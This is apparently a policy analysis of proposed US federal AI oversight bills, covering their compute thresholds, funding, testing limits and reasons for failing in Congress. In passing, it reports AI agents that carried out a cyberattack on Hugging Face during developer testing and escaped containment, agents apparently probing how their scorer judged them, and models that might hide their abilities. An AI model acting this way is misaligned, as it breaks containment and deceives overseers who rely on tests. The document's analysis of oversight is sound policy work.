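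Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would presumably have reported the attack eventually to keep its license. S. 5616 required no incident reports, but it might have helped prevent the attack. It directed the new office to write standards for reducing cyber risks during development and training. Those standards could have included a rule on containing agents during hacking tests, which would have applied if the models were covered.

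Warner used the attack to argue for acting before release. In The Straits Times' *I'm not a doomer*, he complained that much of the bipartisan Senate plan under negotiation dealt with reports after the event. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. He is right that reporting an attack afterwards doesn't protect its first victim. But his July bill would give the NSA access to a model 21 days before it enters commerce, and these agents did their damage during the developer's own testing. The NSA would not yet have had access if the model was still months from release.

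Under S. 5616 and S. 2938, officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, because they could act only against deployment, and a test inside the company is not deployment. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order also covers development and internal use. Under that act, the Secretary of Commerce could have banned hacking tests on machines with a route to the internet without restricting the rest of OpenAI's work.

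Proving that the danger was big enough would have been difficult. The agents' conduct qualifies, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the Secretary would also have needed to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. One can argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could break into a hospital. OpenAI could have answered that it had already contained them, and I suspect most Secretaries would not have pursued the matter further.

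As a milder option, the under secretary could have required OpenAI to obtain an extra assessment from its licensed assessor. The bill allows this after a critical safety incident at a "very large" developer, which OpenAI almost certainly would have been. The assessment could have properly explained what went wrong, but it would not have obliged OpenAI to fix it. The attack is a good example of why Fathom, which supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

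Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill would be hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, which makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure. If Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security might be unable to use its new power in the emergencies it was meant for.

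### A smaller model with the same abilities

Now suppose that a developer trains a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it turns out to be as capable as an older model that was above the threshold. MIRI cited research in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Over a year, that makes training more efficient by a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

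or roughly three. If the older model used C operations, a developer can match it t years later with about C ÷ 3^t. The newer model slips under the threshold when

t = ln(C ÷ 10^26) ÷ ln 3.

For an older model of 2 × 10^26 operations, the wait t is 0.63 years, or less than eight months. The table gives the wait in months for other sizes and for faster progress.

| Older model | Efficiency triples each year | Grows fivefold | Grows tenfold |
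|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 7.6 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 17.6 months | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| 10^27 | 25.2 months | 17.2 months | 12 months |

The fivefold and tenfold columns are illustrations rather than estimates. Faster progress is quite possible, though, because improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capability as much as several times the training compute would, and nobody knows how long either trend will last. Even at the slower rate, unregulated models match the barely covered models of one winter by the next autumn.

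Whether a model is covered also depends on how a bill counts operations. A developer might spend 7 × 10^25 operations on the main training run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts later training, so it would cover this model. S. 5616 refers to the "total quantity" of compute, which probably means the same thing, and S. 2938 says only that the system "was trained" with more than the threshold. None of these bills counts the computing used to run a model, although a model can often do better when given longer to work on a problem.

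Under S. 5616 and S. 2938, officials could suggest a new threshold, but only Congress could adopt it. S. 5061 has no threshold.

The FRONTIER Act handles this worst. The under secretary can only raise the threshold, yet must review it every two years in light of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the thresholds as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but a threshold that can only rise can't stay calibrated as algorithms become more efficient. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure startups that the law would never expand to cover them. They could have done so by allowing a lower threshold only for models that match a covered model on tests of dangerous abilities.

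If the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a model, the order also applies to any model that the same developer later trains substantially on the first one's outputs. Because this provision covers "any model" rather than "any frontier model", a small model trained this way could fall under an order even though none of the Act's ordinary duties would apply to it.

If officials examined the smaller model's predecessor and found nothing alarming, they have less reason to worry about the abilities of a model that only equals it. A year's delay also gives hospitals and software companies time to improve their defenses. But the predecessor may have been acceptable only because of its safeguards, which a new developer does not inherit. That developer might be less careful or intend to publish the weights. A test result for one company's model is also poor evidence of how well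 another company protects its servers.

I think it's best to keep the compute threshold, for certainty, and add a short test for models somewhat below it. Requiring every developer to test every model would waste a lot of people's time.

### Staff and money

Epoch AI's projection implies at least 170 new models above 10^26 operations from 2027 through 2029, or about 57 a year. Some would be foreign models not offered to Americans, but the projection gives a rough idea of a federal body's workload.

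S. 5616 allowed for up to 50 special hires. If a review occupied five of them for the full 90 days, ten teams could each finish about four a year:

10 × 4 = 40 reviews.

That falls short of 57, but the office could also have hired ordinary civil servants, would have borrowed staff from other agencies, and did not have to review every model. If Congress had supplied the full $50 million each year, the office would have had about $880,000 per model. That seems reasonable for judging a developer's results but far too little for repeating a serious biological study.

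The June 2026 House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. That would have come to about $1.75 million per model, or 2.5 percent of Clark's estimate of the computing cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations. CAISI would also have had to write standards and monitor foreign models with the same money, but it could still have run some tests of its own.

The mismatch between duties and resources is worst in S. 2938, which gives officials the most testing to do and specifies no funding for it. Warner's choice of the NSA avoids part of this problem because the agency already has hackers and computers.

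The FRONTIER Act needs fewer federal employees because companies pay for the audits and assessments. Suppose it covered five very large developers and ten merely large ones. In a year, the under secretary would receive about:

- 60 quarterly summaries of internal-use risk
- 10 reports from licensed assessors
- 15 compliance audits
- 57 reports on new models, if every projected model came from a covered American release

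That makes 142 documents, or nearly three a week, not counting incident reports. A few dozen people could read them, but knowing which ones to disbelieve is harder. Someone has to notice that an assessment looks wrong before the under secretary orders a second one, and for that the office would need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

Congress could solve most of the money problem by extending the registration fee to the whole program. If 15 developers split the cost of a $100 million-a-year office equally, each would pay $6.7 million a year. The smallest company in the "large" tier spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, so the fee would be at most 2 percent of that. Very large developers could pay more. The danger is that officials whose budget comes from 15 companies will want to keep those companies happy. Congress should therefore set the fee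 by formula and give the companies no say in how the office spends it.

### What better drafting could not fix

Congress could fix many of the gaps above by redrafting the bills. It could require notice of training runs in S. 2938, a waiting period in S. 5616 and a threshold that can be raised or lowered in the FRONTIER Act, each with a sentence or two. These changes would not give officials a reliable way to tell whether a model is dangerous.

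The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the duties in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, though presented as a list, form a sequence whose most important steps depend on things that do not exist yet. These include methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors to apply them. The same criticism applies to every bill here that relies on evaluations.

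S. 5616 gave the office a year to design its test, and S. 2938 gave the Energy Department 90 days to open its program. Officials could meet either deadline without having a good test.

Fathom responds that the FRONTIER Act does not fix any testing method in law. Competing assessors can therefore improve their methods, which is an advantage over a single government exam. But the under secretary still has to judge those methods before granting a license. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right about the state of the science, a strict under secretary would license nobody, and a lenient one would license assessors whose methods do not work. Provisional licenses that specify what an assessor can't yet measure would be better than either.

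Rare failures are another limit, and more effort only partly removes it. Suppose a trick for getting past a model's safeguards works once in 10,000 attempts. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that it sees no success at all is

0.9999^300 ≈ 0.97.

The team would very probably report that the safeguards held. If the public then made a million such attempts, about 100 would succeed. Automated testing can help by making far more attempts, but for biological weapons an expert may have to judge whether a suspicious answer would work. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what they find.

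The Hugging Face attack also suggests that test scores can be hard to interpret. If METR is right that the agents were trying to work out how the scorer judged them, a high score might show either that a model is good at hacking or that it has found out what the scorer rewards. A low score could also mislead if a model had reasons to look weak. Of the five proposals, only S. 2938 expressly directs testers to look for a model hiding its abilities, but that instruction does not explain how.

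These limits are most serious for the power to forbid a release, because officials would mostly have to justify using it with test results. They matter less for incident reports, since a company can report an escape without understanding why it happened. Containment is also easier to check than how a model is inclined to behave. An inspector can find out whether a test machine has a route to the internet, and whether anyone reads the messages agents leave for one another, without knowing how to measure scheming.

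## Why none of the proposals became law

Most bills in Congress fail, whatever their subject. During the 118th Congress, from January 2023 to January 2025, members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law. That figure adds the 2023 total in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) to the 2024 total in the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The first session produced 34 laws, and the National Archives' *118th Congress* counts 240 for the second:

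274 ÷ 16,554 ≈ 1.7 percent.

The 118th Congress enacted fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s, according to data from Quorum, a public affairs firm, cited in Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

Counting laws this way leaves out the bills that Congress folds into larger ones, such as the annual defense bill. The Niskanen Center, a policy research group, reports that the two Congresses from 2019 to 2022 absorbed more than 1,000 bills this way. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. Volden and Wiseman found in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (2025) that none became law under its own number, but much of the text of 11 became law as part of other bills. If the 118th Congress absorbed about 500 bills in all, the success rate rises to 4.7 percent.

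Suppose, then, that seven of the AI bills each had a 5 percent chance: Cantwell-Young, Thune-Klobuchar, S. 5616, S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and Warner's two. If their chances were independent, the probability that all seven would fail is

0.95^7 ≈ 0.70.

Judging by how ordinary bills fare, the failure of all seven proposals is roughly what one would expect even if Congress had no particular objection to overseeing AI. The comparison is imperfect because the proposals' chances were neither equal nor independent, and many ordinary bills have sponsors who never expect them to pass.

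Few bills become law, so the stage at which a bill stopped is more informative than the fact that it failed. Senate committees sent 547 of that Congress's 5,646 Senate bills to the full chamber, about one in ten, and about 90 became law. Even Gary Peters of Michigan, who tops Volden and Wiseman's ranking of Senate Democrats by legislative effectiveness, introduced 152 bills, of which 15 became law. Committees sent both the Cantwell-Young and Thune-Klobuchar bills to the full Senate, so these bills got further than most.

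### Too little time

S. 5616 failed almost entirely because its sponsors introduced it 15 days before the Congress ended. The Senate numbers its bills in order of introduction, and the highest-numbered one in the Congressional Record's list of new laws is S. 5355. None of the roughly 290 later Senate bills became law.

A bill can move faster than that if nobody with power wants to stop it. In 2023, Congress passed the bill raising the debt ceiling, and Biden signed it, within five days of its introduction. A bill to declassify information on the origin of COVID-19 took 19 days. The end of a Congress can be a good time to pass a bill that has already been through committee. With two weeks left, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counted only 137 laws, half the final number. S. 5616 had not been through committee.

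The bill came late, eight months after Romney and his colleagues published their framework. Some of that time must have gone into drafting. But Romney already thought in June that the proposal was unlikely to pass that year, so the sponsors probably had little reason to hurry.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 with 15 months left in the 119th Congress, so lack of time does not explain why it got no hearing.

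### The Commerce Committee and its chairs

S. 5616 and S. 2938 both went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and neither appears to have had a hearing or a markup there. Of the five sponsors of S. 5616, only Moran sat on the committee. The bill was pending for only two weeks while Cantwell was chair, so its failure is not evidence that she opposed it.

Cruz had far longer with S. 2938. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sat on his committee; they had held their hearings in Judiciary. His committee did have time for AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), one of its subcommittees held a hearing on Trump's AI Action Plan less than three weeks before the two senators introduced their bill.

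Volden and Wiseman's work suggests that a seat would have helped. They score members by how many bills they sponsor, how far those bills get and how substantial they are, with 1.0 as the average. Senate committee chairs averaged 1.51 in the 118th Congress, a fairly modest advantage over the averages of 1.11 for the majority party and 0.88 for the minority. House chairs averaged 1.05 laws each, the lowest rate in data going back to 1973, which they attribute to party leaders taking power from committees.

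But these scores measure a chair's success in passing bills, whereas Cruz's power over S. 2938 lay in being able to ignore it. A majority leader can bypass an unwilling chair because Senate rules allow a bill to go straight to the calendar, but Thune had no reason to do that for Hawley and Blumenthal. He was working on a rival bill with Cruz, and he had once chaired Commerce, as Kight and colleagues note. Cruz's inaction and Thune's preference for the rival bill together explain why S. 2938 did not become law better than anything else in the record.

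Committee control does less to explain why the other proposals failed. The licensing framework never reached a committee, and the Cantwell-Young bill got through one. In the House, the difficulty was the number of committees. The Federal Bar Association found that AI issues fall under more than two dozen congressional committees, and a broad bill can stall in any committee it has to pass through.

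### A preference for small bills

The Senate leaders' 2024 roadmap left the hard questions to committees, which favored modest existing bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar pattern across the federal government, where most efforts other than broad frameworks have consisted of agencies using their existing powers, assessing whether they need more, and getting voluntary commitments from companies.

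This preference does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because the small bills failed too. The Cantwell-Young bill, which was purely voluntary, died in the 118th Congress. Its sponsors tried again in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), but it does not appear to have become law since.

State legislatures passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Most were narrow, and few concerned frontier models. But the states faced the same technology and many of the same lobbyists as Congress. One important difference is that in most state legislatures, a majority can pass a bill without first getting 60 percent support to end debate.

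The preference for small bills had weakened by September 2026, when even Thune was negotiating over binding duties for frontier developers.

### Disagreement over the design

The Senate never voted on the licensing proposals, on S. 5616 or on S. 2938, so it is unknown how many senators opposed each of them. The recorded votes of these years were on other matters, such as Biden's order and the moratorium on state laws. Sponsorship is a poor substitute for a vote count. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists one Republican, two Democrats and an independent as cosponsors of Romney's bill, but other senators had only two weeks to join them.

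Disagreement over substance most likely kept the 2023 framework from becoming law. A bill would have had to settle questions that the one-page text left open, such as its scope and its treatment of open-weight models, and the two senators would have lost supporters however they answered.

Later sponsors chose which risks to cover, and each choice drew new objections. Romney's short list disappointed people worried about loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal's longer list made it easy for opponents to call the testing program open-ended. Obernolte and Trahan tried to offer something to everybody in their June 2026 draft. The Washington Examiner called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

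Many of the old arguments about scope fell away in 2026, because the Senate negotiators and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all concentrated on catastrophic risks. They still had to settle who would run the tests and who could stop a model. Few of the texts covered open weights in much detail.

### What the AI companies' money can explain

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules to replace state ones. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, wanted stricter oversight. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

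| Network | Spending on the midterms | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

The groups raised larger sums. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million and Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that they were independent of the groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

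None of this money can explain why the early proposals failed. In December 2025, the CNN story *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) described Leading the Future as a new network running its first candidate ads. By then, S. 5616 had been dead for almost a year, and the licensing framework for longer. Moreover, OpenAI and Microsoft were asking for AI licensing in 2023.

The win counts are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The contest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, is a better test. He lost a Democratic primary for the House even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. In South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024, the industry's allies spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate who also lost.

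The ads were seldom about AI. One for Celeste Maloy, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, simply repeated Trump's praise of her. Both networks also largely stayed out of the general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), so the November results are a poor test of their spending.

Campaign spending can also influence Congress without winning a race. A member who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to sponsor a bill, and that decision would not appear in any filing. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group, told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would bring results in the next Congress. He may be right, but this was a prediction, and the industry had not yet won what it most wanted, which was limits on state AI laws. Congress rejected such limits twice in 2025 because members of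 both parties opposed them, as NOTUS points out.

The disclosures are incomplete. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors, according to the tracking project Citation Needed. Companies that lobby Congress must report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but they don't have to disclose how much they spent on a particular bill or which side they took. A large total could therefore include lobbying both for and against a bill.

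The evidence indicates that companies shaped the terms of the debate, above all by making preemption a condition of their support, and that their money may have frightened some members. It does not show that campaign spending caused any of these bills to fail.

### The president and state law

Trump's opposition began to matter when he won the 2024 election and Republican senators lost their reason to bargain with Democrats. It does not explain why no proposal became law in 2023 and most of 2024, when Biden was unlikely to veto a law creating a reporting duty because he had imposed a similar one himself.

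By September 2026 the president's opposition was a serious obstacle. Kight and colleagues reported that he was insisting that he alone should have authority to regulate AI. A president can often stop a bill without vetoing it, because congressional leaders are reluctant to use scarce floor time on one he would veto. The threat of a veto is also credible. Biden vetoed 13 measures during the 118th Congress, according to the Congressional Record's tables, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

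Republicans also had to think about their own elections. Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A Republican who favored mandatory testing could expect a worse score.

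Trump's influence is hard to separate from the views Republicans already held. Cruz was already objecting to a voluntary institute in July 2024, when Trump was out of office, and Thune kept negotiating in September 2026 after Trump had dismissed the danger. Trump's opposition probably made Republicans who already had doubts more reluctant, without determining every Republican's position.

The demand to preempt state law came too late to explain why the first two Senate designs failed, but it was a much bigger obstacle in 2026. A bill that displaced state rules lost many Democrats and some Republicans, while one that left those rules in place gave most companies little reason to support it. Obernolte and Trahan disagreed over preemption.

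OpenAI wanted AI regulated only at the federal level, while Anthropic supported the efforts of states such as California and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times. But Anthropic's draft bill would also have preempted some state rules, so the two companies disagreed more about how strong federal rules should be than about whether there should be a single set.

### The race with China

Members of both parties argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. "We cannot allow China to leap ahead of us," Coons said in *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025).

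The argument that the US must stay dominant in AI cannot explain much about which bills fail, because nearly everyone accepts it. Romney's group put American dominance in the title of a bill that would have let an official forbid the release of an AI model. Fear of losing that dominance has also helped other regulation of the AI industry. In November 2026, Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the defense bill, Lau and colleagues report, although those limits would cost American companies sales.

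The argument is stronger against rules that delay releases than against oversight in general, and opponents tend to overstate the delay. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year and each has to wait 45 days for government testing. If the company can train the next model during the wait, the fourth arrives 45 days late, not 180. That could still hurt if a Chinese rival is only a month behind. A requirement to report incidents would cause almost no delay.

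The China argument helps explain why Thune and Cruz wanted a "light touch" and sponsors kept shortening the review period. Opponents could use it as a respectable objection to almost any bill, but it seldom helped them decide which one to oppose.

### Whether it was too early to legislate

One possible view is that Congress was right to do nothing, because officials had no reliable way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one and a law would have made them guess. Johnson came close to saying this in September 2026, when he told reporters that Congress was "not the expert" because its members were not in the laboratories.

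S. 5616 is the best evidence for waiting to legislate. The bill limited what the office could test for, and those limits looked out of date less than two years later, when the most alarming incident involved AI agents that acted on their own. Because fewer than 2 percent of bills pass, a mistake in a statute can last for years.

The same figure supports the opposite conclusion, that Congress should set up an office and collect information before the evidence is decisive. If Congress is that slow, it cannot wait that long and still respond in time. Incident reports, for example, can be collected without a mature science of testing. S. 2938 would also have expired after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would have limited the harm from a bad first draft.

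Because tests of AI models were immature in 2023 and 2024, Congress had good reason to withhold the power to license or forbid a model. This was a poor reason to reject notice of training runs or incident reports, and it was no reason to reject the Cantwell-Young bill, which would have made permanent an institute meant to improve the tests. Senators who were waiting for better science should have strongly supported the bill. Cruz opposed it because he saw it as a step toward regulation.

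The argument that it was too early to legislate is a better defense of the outcome than an explanation of it. Some members surely held back because they felt unqualified, but the bill that would have done the most to advance the science met the same resistance as the others.

### What changed in 2026

Public indifference, if it was ever a cause, had disappeared by the end of 2026. Gold reported a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and such majorities often have little effect on Congress. The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of the summer gave members a reason to act on public opinion. Jeffries called for slower development, and by Election Day two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society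 more harm than good.

Some business leaders had also come to support stricter oversight. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan that included mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. In 2024, sponsors who wanted the government to be able to stop a release had few such allies.

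After the Democratic victory in November, Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, and the next sponsors will have up to two years to pass a bill. These changes remove the two obstacles that best explain why S. 2938 and S. 5616 failed, but sponsors will still face the filibuster and Trump's veto.

The new House members may also make preemption harder to settle. They include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, whom NDTV Profit calls the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws. Both will probably vote for strong federal oversight, but it is hard to imagine either voting to cancel his own state's law in return.
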